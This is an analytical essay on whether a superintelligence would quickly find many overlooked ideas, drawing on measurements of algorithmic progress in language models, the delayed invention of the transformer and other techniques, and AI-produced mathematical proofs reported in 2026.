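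Einstein's work in 1905 suggests how far ahead of others one of the most capable humans can get. In one year he published special relativity, a theory of how molecules jostle small particles, and the proposal that light comes in packets. Overall he was far ahead of other physicists, but on at least two of the three problems others weren't many years behind. William Sutherland published the main formula of the theory about particles that same year, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had most of the mathematics of special relativity. The proposal about light is probably the one that would have taken others longest to find, since most physicists rejected it until the 1920s.

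AI may also pass the best humans gradually rather than jump from below them to far above them. A system slightly better than the best human would find the ideas just out of human reach, and its successors would find the next ones. Each new system would still be the first at its level, so gradual progress wouldn't by itself use up the ideas, but they might come in a steady stream instead of all at once.

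### One missing paradigm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that people have overlooked one enormous idea, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack. The instructions for building a human brain have to fit in our rather small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, so he infers that the brain's method of learning can't be very complicated. Most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units. People with this one design have invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors' brains evolved to handle.

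Byrnes expects that once a system of this kind can do something impressive that language models can't, researchers will need very little further work to reach superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. By his reckoning, the same step takes millions of person-years in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system as capable as a human, using a thousand times less compute than companies used for language models in 2022. If so, large companies have had enough compute since roughly 2017, close to a decade.

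Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would have found such an idea by now. He concedes that it is rather rare for a sudden breakthrough of great commercial value to have been possible for years before anybody made it, but his counterexamples include suitcases with wheels, Bitcoin, and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been unsolved for over 160 years when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs look simple once somebody has found them, so an idea can be simple and still be very hard to find.

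But the brain shows only that such a method exists. Byrnes himself says nobody knows how the cortex works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars. If finding out requires measurements neuroscientists can't yet make, an ingredient is missing and AI researchers haven't overlooked anything. He expects the 100,000 or so existing papers on the brain to supply the details quickly once somebody understands the outline, but nobody understands it yet.

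Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*. He argued that somebody will have a worse version of the method before anyone has the complete one. Companies would run that version on huge computer clusters and combine it with language models, so it would automate much of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Greenblatt added that modern language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet turning that core into today's systems took years of work. He estimated that even in Go, strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more compute than skilled play.

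Byrnes answered that the worse versions would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would notice them until the work was almost finished. Another commenter objected that evolution improves things in small steps, so each part of the brain must have been useful on its own. A third replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step, but a piece-by-piece copy of a modern one may not run until you add the last piece. That is a fair account of how success could come suddenly, but it gives no reason to think that the last piece would take an AI from useless to superhuman, and Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends on a jump like that.

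The size of the missing idea is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* presents the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, the transformer in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and considers where a new paradigm would branch off. A new paradigm would very likely still use neural networks, since the brain is one. If it also kept most of what came later, it would be one more advance like those AI researchers have made every few years.

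In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, Byrnes withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau" and said that, if forced to guess, he would have expected them to be less capable than they were. He still thought that another paradigm would overtake them and that they struggled with problems unlike anything people had written about. AI systems have since proved major theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, which counts against that last claim, at least in mathematics.

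Even if Byrnes is right, his argument is mostly about what happens before superintelligence arrives. He expects human researchers to find the missing idea, with language models as useful tools, and thinks the most important step will already have been taken by the time AI is excellent at AI research. Superintelligence would then be the result of the overlooked breakthrough, and how many others it would find is a separate question. Byrnes does expect AI to improve well beyond the human brain, but much of what he lists, such as more neurons, faster thinking and copying, would require no further breakthrough.

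## Which model fits the history of machine learning?

Language models are a good test of the two models of progress because researchers have published many ideas for improving them and others have measured how much those ideas helped. But the measurements conflict on whether most of the progress came from a steady flow of ideas or from one or two big ones.

### One big idea or many small ones?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took a statistical approach. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a formula that relates a network's prediction error L to its size N (how many adjustable numbers it has) and the amount of text D it trains on:

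**L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. They represented better algorithms by multiplying N and D by factors that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a 2020 network counts as larger than a 2015 network with the same N. They fitted the growth rates to the published errors and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

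Over nine years, that rate would make algorithms about 22,000 times as efficient. This figure is an extrapolation, since no two models in the data differ by nearly that much. The transformer accounts for a factor of about seven (range 3 to 46), a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. On these numbers, most of the progress came from many other improvements arriving at a regular pace, much as the steady-succession model predicts.

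*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reached a very different conclusion by running experiments. The researchers took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, gives 21.7, but in a direct comparison the modern network was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. The combined gain is smaller because the improvements' effects partly overlap.

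If overlap like this is typical, the small improvements that companies might have missed would also add up to less. With the same proportional overlap, a hundred improvements that each give 5% on their own would make training about 26 times as efficient, compared with 130 times if they didn't overlap.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9 times to 29 times when the target error was lowered, and it would have been about 77 times at the amounts of compute typical of 2017. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose advantage grows with the compute used. The total gain projected to 2023 is about 3,400 times, the product of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from correcting a mistake about how large to make networks, and 2.6 from everything else.

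Steven Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) how the statistical method could hide this. Suppose everybody switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, the method would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or about 39% a year, even though nobody had a new idea after 2018.

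The distortion is smaller over short periods. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that triples its training compute between 2025 and 2026. Its new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at the larger scale, and 2.5 times at the smaller one. These numbers are invented, but a company that compares its algorithms every year would exaggerate the gain much less than a study covering a decade.

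The experiments also have weaknesses. The largest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters, so the comparison with 2023 extrapolates the trend over roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so poor settings may explain some of the measured gap. Ho makes the first criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), but he also accepts that his own study went too far in assuming that every company's algorithms were equally good at any given date. The true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated.

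I trust the experiments more on the main point because they compare algorithms directly. Byrnes goes further, estimating that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He takes this as some evidence that people working on a machine learning method quickly get close to the best it can do. But his estimate covers only the improvements people found, so it would be the same if they had missed another factor of a hundred.

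### Better text

Neither study separates better algorithms from better data very well. Beren complained in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain, since much of it is better training text. Patel and Han measured this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They paired each year's standard public network design with each year's public text collection, trained the combinations, and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

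At the largest scale tested, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, and switching designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Switching both made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57 times per year, again well below the 44 times you would get by multiplying the two separate gains.

Part of the improvement in training text since 2019 seems to have been possible already in 2019, if somebody had done the work. Most of the newer collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that was already large by then, and a simple program can learn to sort good pages from bad. But FineWeb-Edu, a collection from 2024, relied on a large language model to grade pages for educational value, and no model in 2019 could have done that well. That part of the improvement became possible only a year or two before people did it.

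Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could find many of these improvements by trial and error, training networks on different text and keeping whatever worked. If so, many such researchers might speed up this part of AI research without unusual insight.

The factor of 12 may not apply to the largest models. Large networks can cope with more bad text because they have more capacity to spare, and strict filtering eventually leaves too little text to train on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a bigger study in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other. Patel and Han also think their experiment undervalues better designs, because many of those designs mainly let companies train much larger networks without the training breaking down.

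### Could people have invented the transformer in 2015?

If the transformer supplied most of the gain from new designs, its lag matters more than any other design's. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It can't process the 500th word until it has processed the 499 before it, and it tends to lose details from early in the text.

A transformer compares all the words with each other directly, using a method called attention. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, which represents the kind of information needed there, a key, which represents the kind of information the word can supply, and a value, which holds the information itself. It then replaces each word's list with a weighted average of all the values:

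**output for word i = Σ w_ij × v_j, with w_ij proportional to e^(q_i · k_j / √d)**

Here q_i is the query for word i, k_j and v_j are the key and value for word j, and d is the length of the queries and keys. The weights for each word add up to one. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", the network might give "dog" most of the weight when it processes "tired". The network can do this for every word at once, which suits graphics chips (GPUs) because they are fast at running many similar calculations in parallel.

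Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, says in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that its main attraction was how well it suited modern chips. These chips do arithmetic faster than they move data, and an LSTM spends most of its time moving data. Shazeer overheard colleagues in a hallway suggesting that they replace LSTMs with attention, and joined them.

The transformer paper came out in June 2017, and most of what went into the design was older.

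| Part of the transformer | First published in a similar form | Months before the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, as an addition to a translation network that read word by word | September 2014 | 33 |
| Adam, the procedure for adjusting the network's numbers | December 2014 | 30 |
| Connections that let information skip layers, controlled by gates | May 2015 | 25 |
| The same connections without gates | December 2015 | 18 |
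| Attention in a language network that doesn't read word by word | June 2016 | 12 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps signals at a stable size | July 2016 | 11 |

Sholto Douglas's claim that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier puts the date in mid-2015. Neither layer normalisation nor skip connections without gates existed then. If the inventors needed both first, the lag between the transformer becoming possible and being invented was only 11 months. But both are simple changes to techniques that existed in 2015, and a good researcher might have come up with them while trying to make the network work. In that case the lag was at least 25 months, and perhaps 33.

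It's easy to underestimate in hindsight how hard the transformer was to invent. *You Could've Invented Transformers* sketches a series of small, sensible steps from word counts to a full transformer, but researchers published two of those steps, dynamic convolutions and MLP-Mixer, in 2019 and 2021, after the transformer itself. It also calls the move to queries, keys and values the trickiest step, and says the real inventors got there by a great deal of trial and error. However, Patel says that many researchers before 2017 already saw attention as a way to train networks in parallel and carry information across long texts, so they had a reason to explore it.

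*Five Months in Munich* (2026) discusses a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, which later turned out to be mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of attention. Some people would measure the lag from then, which would make it 26 years. But Schmidhuber couldn't have used a transformer the way Google did, even if he had thought of one. The smaller of the two original transformers took about 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations to train. A workstation in 1991 could do roughly ten million a second, so the training would have taken about 10,000 years.

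By 2015 this was no longer a problem. Google trained the smaller transformer in 12 hours on eight of Nvidia's P100 chips, which came out in 2016. Based on the chip speeds given in the transformer paper, eight of Nvidia's best chips from 2015 would have taken about 19 hours, and eight from 2013 about 31 hours. For comparison, the best-known LSTM translation system of 2014 trained for about ten days on eight GPUs.

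The transformer's advantage would have been obvious too, at least in translation. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that it matched that 2014 system with 61 times less compute. Other improvements made in the meantime account for part of this gain, but even a fifth of it would have been easy to notice.

A researcher in 2015 could have built something very close to a transformer, tried it on a different problem, seen it perform badly, and gone back to LSTMs. A popular test at the time used the Penn Treebank, a collection of only about a million words, and Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. The original transformer was also hard to train. Its inventors had to begin with very small adjustments to the network and increase them gradually, and training often fails without this step.

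So Douglas is probably right that the transformer could have come in 2015, and I estimate its lag at one to three years. That is longer than the few months typical of the steady-succession model, but short enough that somebody else might well have found it soon after 2017. Researchers at Facebook published a fast translation network with no LSTM five weeks before the transformer paper, though it used convolutions, which combine nearby words, instead of relying mainly on attention.

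### Four other delays

The transformer is only one case, and a few others had quite different causes.

| Idea | Possible from about | Found or widely used from about | Lag | Likely reasons for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | 1986 | 2010 | 24 years | Habit, slow computers and little interest in deep networks |
| The right balance of network size and text | 2020 | 2022 | 2 years | Trust in an earlier result, and expensive experiments |
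| FlashAttention | 2018 | 2022 | 4 years | Few people knew both AI and chip programming well |
| Recurrent networks that train in parallel | 2012 | 2016 | 4 years | Unclear advantage over other designs |

A neural network is made of simple units that add up their inputs and pass the total through a function. For decades most researchers used smooth S-shaped functions, which flatten at both ends. During training, the signal used to adjust the network's numbers is multiplied by the slope of this function at every layer. For one common S-shaped function the slope is never more than a quarter, so after ten layers this factor alone can shrink the signal to about a millionth of its original size. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope is one for positive totals.

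Rectified linear units caught on only around 2010, although Kunihiko Fukushima had used them in a network in 1969 and the standard method for training networks with several layers had become widely known in 1986. In a test reported in the 2012 AlexNet paper, a network with these units learned six times as fast as one with an S-shaped function.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, later rebuilt a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits, and cut its errors by 60% without making it larger. Rectified linear units were one of several changes he made. He also trained the network for longer, which would have meant a longer wait in 1989, but most of what he added was simple mathematics that researchers could have written down then. His result is some evidence that deep networks were already worth training on the computers of the 1980s, so slow hardware is not a good reason to count the lag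 as shorter. Rectified linear units are probably the clearest case in machine learning of a useful idea that researchers neglected for a long time.

The error about network size was corrected sooner. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published rules for dividing training compute between a larger network and more text. They recommended that a company with ten times as much compute make its network about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022 DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. It showed this by training Chinchilla, a network a quarter the size of its earlier Gopher, on over four times as much text. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and did considerably better. Ho and colleagues calculate that the new rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of recent large models.

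*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and that finding it took many expensive experiments. The first point seems right because the two rules give similar results at the scales OpenAI tested. I'm less convinced by the second. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later researchers traced the error to a few details, such as leaving some of the network's parameters out of the count and using the same warm-up period for networks of every size. Somebody could have found these with small experiments in 2020. Instead, companies trained very large networks on too little text for two years, although they had a strong financial reason to check.

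FlashAttention calculates exactly the same attention faster. The obvious method writes a table with an entry for every pair of words to the GPU's main memory, then reads it back. For a text of a thousand words, the table has a million entries. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's much faster local memory, and never stores the whole table. This requires calculating the weighted averages before all the scores are available, and Nvidia researchers had published a suitable trick in 2018. Tri Dao and colleagues combined these ideas in 2022.

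In some cases the new method made training about three times as fast. It relies on the principle Shazeer mentions, that arithmetic is fast and moving data is slow, which people in the field knew well. Many of them had spent the intervening years on approximate kinds of attention that needed less arithmetic but often ran no faster.

The effect on the whole field was smaller. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, compares how much of their chips' maximum speed large training runs used. One run from 2019 used 30%, Llama 3.1 used 38–43% in 2024, and the best run listed used 55%. All such tricks together therefore gave less than a twofold improvement, although keeping tens of thousands of chips busy is harder than keeping one busy. There may not be much left to find here either. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines a public contest to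 train a small language model as fast as possible, and attributes a speed-up of only 1.1 times between 2024 and 2026 to improvements that didn't reduce the arithmetic. The contest's starting point already included FlashAttention.

The last case is a kind of network that people may have abandoned too soon. An LSTM is one of several recurrent networks, meaning networks that read text in order and update a running summary. In a simplified version, the update for each word is

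**h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + b_t**

where h_t is the summary after word t. If a_t and b_t depend only on the current word, a computer can work them all out at once. It can also merge neighbouring updates, because two in a row have the same form as one: the combined a is a_2 × a_1 and the combined b is a_2 × b_1 + b_2. Merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes nine rounds for 512 words instead of 512 steps. An ordinary LSTM can't use this shortcut because its a and b depend on the previous summary.

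*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng et al., 2024) removed that dependence from the LSTM of 1997 and a similar network of 2014. On texts of 512 units, the new versions trained 235 and 175 times as fast per step as the originals, and they did about as well as transformers in small tests. Computer scientists had known the merging method since at least 1990, and GPUs became standard in AI after 2012. In 2016 and 2017, researchers built recurrent networks with much of the same advantage, but most of the field moved to transformers anyway.

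It isn't clear that anybody missed a breakthrough here. The small tests don't show how these networks would perform at the scale of a modern language model, and removing the dependence on the summary makes some kinds of memory harder. Related designs have come back, though, in production models such as Jamba and Qwen3-Next, which mix them with attention, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. That suggests they're useful alongside the transformer, but it doesn't show that an improved LSTM could have replaced it.

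### Near misses

People who think lags are short can point out that landmark papers in AI often had a close precursor 2 to 18 months earlier. Neural networks running on GPUs won image-recognition contests in 2011, the year before AlexNet. ResNet, which used skip connections without gates, came seven months after a version with gates. In November 2021, Google researchers trained language models to write out intermediate steps, and two months later others at the company showed that large models would do this after seeing a few examples.

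This shows that once somebody gets close to an important idea, the last step usually follows quickly. It is weaker evidence of how long the whole idea had been possible. If related papers appear about twice a year, the latest one will usually be less than six months old when the breakthrough arrives, whether the breakthrough had been possible for one year or twenty.

The gap also depends on which paper counts as the precursor. Sepp Hochreiter proposed a form of skip connection for recurrent networks in a 1991 thesis, which would make ResNet's lag 24 years instead of seven months. The image generators that took off after 2020 use diffusion, a method researchers first described in 2015. If early work like this is excluded as too distant, the remaining gaps will be short.

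Weighting each lag by how much the idea contributed is more informative. In its projection to 2023, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale to the transformer, about 16% to the correction to network size, and about 12% to everything else. If the lag was 11 to 33 months for the transformer, 26 months for the correction, and six months for each of the other improvements, the weighted average is 13 to 29 months.

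By Little's law, the stock of available ideas over this period would have been worth about one to two and a half years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, a superintelligence that found the whole stock in a year, along with that year's usual ideas, would have made overall progress 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast. This would be a modest gain. The estimate leaves out improvements in data, ideas nobody has found yet, and further ideas that the new ones would have made possible.

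The average also hides how much the stock of undiscovered ideas varied from year to year. In most years, apparently none of the ideas we now know about was both as good as the transformer and ready to be discovered, but for one to three years one was. What a superintelligence would find on arrival might depend mostly on whether another idea that good was available at the time.

### Gains that shrink

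Researchers keep publishing improvements that hardly anybody adopts, but many of these probably don't work very well, so they aren't good evidence that hundreds of other ideas have been overlooked. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested dozens of published changes to the transformer in a single program on the same tasks. Most made no meaningful difference, and those that helped were mostly either minor or originally developed in that program.

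The study didn't search for the best settings for each change, so some changes may have been better than their results suggest. But a few of those that did well, including a different way of normalising signals and a new kind of unit, are now standard in large language models. The field seems to have been fairly good at picking out the changes that worked.

Chance can produce a long list of false improvements even when researchers are honest. If they try 100 useless changes and results typically vary by about 2% between runs, the best change will look about 5% better than the original, and somebody is likely to write a paper about it.

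Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found something similar with optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's numbers during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen and colleagues compared ten optimizers on networks of four sizes and carefully searched for good settings for each, including AdamW. The best new optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on networks with 100 million adjustable numbers, but only 1.1 times as fast on those with 1.2 billion. Some of the earlier papers had compared a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW.

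Twenty improvements of 1.4 times each would multiply to more than 800 times, while twenty of 1.1 times would multiply to less than seven, and any overlap between improvements would reduce both totals. A superintelligence that read every paper on training language models would find far smaller gains than the abstracts report, although it might be much better than people at telling which results to believe.

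Small experiments can also mislead by making a good method look bad. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some methods make small networks worse but large ones better. Such a method would fail its first small test, and researchers would probably drop it without publishing anything. Nobody knows how many good ideas researchers have dropped this way, because there is no list of them to check.

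## What do the AI proofs of 2026 show about missed results?

Nobody can list the ideas that AI researchers have overlooked, but mathematicians do keep lists of problems they have failed to solve. In 2026, AI began solving these problems in large numbers. Patel recalls that two years earlier, the best models could barely solve any high-school competition problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 major open problems. The next morning, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Mathematics is the first field in which AI has searched on this scale for results that human experts had not reached.

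Taken literally, Fortnow's comparison implies a stock of available results worth more than 30 years of progress at the old pace, compared with one to two and a half years for ideas in language models. But famous open problems are a biased sample, because a problem becomes famous by staying unsolved for a long time. Even if mathematicians answered most questions within a year and left only the hardest for AI, everything AI solved would have a long lag. The individual proofs are more informative because they give some idea of what people had been missing.

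### Three ways to miss a result

Sometimes known methods are enough to solve a problem, but nobody tries the right combination. Other problems take more patience or a wider range of knowledge than any person has, and some need a new idea.

The Jacobian conjecture looks like a case where people had everything they needed. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches small volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if this is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The problem goes back to a proposal by Ludwig Kraus in 1884, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on social media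 and credited Anthropic's model Fable:

**F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )**

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so F has no inverse. Anyone who can multiply polynomials can check this, and a mathematician could have done so in 1884, which makes the lag up to 142 years. But finding the example is much harder than checking it. A map of this kind can have up to 360 coefficients, far too many for blind trial and error.

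In September, OpenAI used a team of 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for how fluids move. The agents took 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models write. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Brown said that splitting work between agents is less efficient than having one agent think for longer, but much faster.

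OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, seems to contain a new idea. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages that her husband Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also thought a proof using a more natural code might exist, so the new idea may not have been necessary.

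It's often hard to tell a new idea from a new combination of old ones. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Bill Gasarch (2026) suspects that 99% of theorems use only known mathematics. In May he suggested that AI's successes might be rare, perhaps limited to counterexamples built from known methods, but by September he had withdrawn that suggestion.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

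In the problem 3-SAT, a computer receives a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and has to decide whether all of them can hold at once. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Faster methods exist, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero.

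Much of the evidence for such conjectures was that people had failed to refute them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, includes a two-year-old draft about why people believed similar conjectures. Its first reason is that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, though it says this is "not mathematical evidence". This reasoning relies on something like the steady-succession model, since failure to find an algorithm is good evidence that none exists only if people usually find the algorithms that do. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove it soon.

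OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Its algorithm takes roughly this many steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026):

**2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)**

Here C is a constant. The factor log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly: with logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 when n is 2^100 and still 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. Using the paper's own settings, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote that he is sure no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard practical method.

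According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found its own refutation on 16 October, using 14 million tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. At the rate Patel used for Navier–Stokes, 14 million tokens is about five months of one person's thinking. Many mathematicians have spent longer than that on a single problem, so the result didn't take inhuman persistence, unless the figure leaves out many failed attempts. Broad knowledge may have helped, since the paper's 92 references range from 3-SAT to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system.

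OpenAI's paper is 67 pages long (Hermes 2026, *ETH Is Dead*). Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an "elementary and self-contained" 18-page proof (Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). They used ChatGPT extensively but wrote that the main ideas were their own.

A short, elementary proof suggests that known methods would have been enough. Most people who used the hypothesis assumed it to show that other problems were hard, so they had little reason to try to disprove it. But the speed of the simplification overstates how easy the discovery was, because Mazor and Pass already knew the hypothesis was false and had other proofs to start from. Suppose a proof requires eight choices, with ten plausible options for each. Somebody starting from nothing faces 100 million combinations,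 while somebody who already knows half the choices faces 10,000.

The lag is also uncertain. It could be as long as 27 years, counting from 1999. But Anthropic's paper cites a 2023 proof by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski that two conjectures in the area, one about tensors and one about the difficulty of a search problem, can't both be true. If that proof was an essential clue, the lag was only about three years. Even so, this is the strongest of the three examples of a result that people could have found and didn't.

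### Multiplying matrices

The standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large matrices can be cut into four blocks, and each block into four smaller ones, so the saving repeats at every level and the total falls to about n^2.81. The lowest possible power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and by 2026 people had proved that it is at most about 2.37.

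Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in this, though he saw no strong argument for it. OpenAI's October release contained a method with an exponent of 9/4 (2.25), along with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. On 24 November the company released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

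The second proof surprised Aaronson more. He had never expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Such a proof is hard because it has to rule out every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. Matrix multiplication can be written as a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of very simple tensors that add up to it, which is also the number of multiplications needed. Strassen's method works because the rank for 2-by-2 matrices is at most seven. To prove a limit on all methods, one has to show that the rank for large matrices can't be too small.

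OpenAI's proof does this by connecting tensor rank to Euclidean geometry in a new way, according to Daniel Lowengrub's *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (2026), so this part of the result probably needed a new idea. The faster method is harder to classify. The exponent wasn't an untried problem, since people had worked on it for over fifty years, but outside researchers re-proved the method within weeks, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). The widespread belief that the exponent is 2 may also have steered people away from the answer, because someone sure of that won't spend years trying to prove that it's higher.

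The same geometric framework also led to proofs of several other limits and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Finding one idea quickly led to others, which could make the gain from superintelligence large. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, is another example. For about sixty years, the best method took N log N steps for a signal of length N. In October, OpenAI reduced the power of the logarithm from 1 to just below 1. Seven weeks later, it reduced the power to about a half and proved that no method of the same kind can do better.

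Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP a few hours before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's had a stronger bound (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). This looks like the multiple discovery that a supporter of short lags would expect, except that the discoverers are AI systems. The timing could be misleading, because companies choose when to publish. For example, Anthropic had its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for ten days before OpenAI announced one. But Claude must have found that refutation independently, which suggests that once AI is good enough to find a result, more than one system can find it quickly.

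### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close to its expected value as it would if primes were scattered at random. Most mathematicians believed the hypothesis but had no proof.

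In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before. By October AI had proved that every zero lies within 3/8 of the line, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalisation of it.

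Alpöge was much more involved in this proof than anyone had been in Claude's work on 3-SAT. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument about an easier version of the problem, which involves counting the solutions to an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial that is zero m times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most d/m solutions, and a larger m gives a tighter limit.

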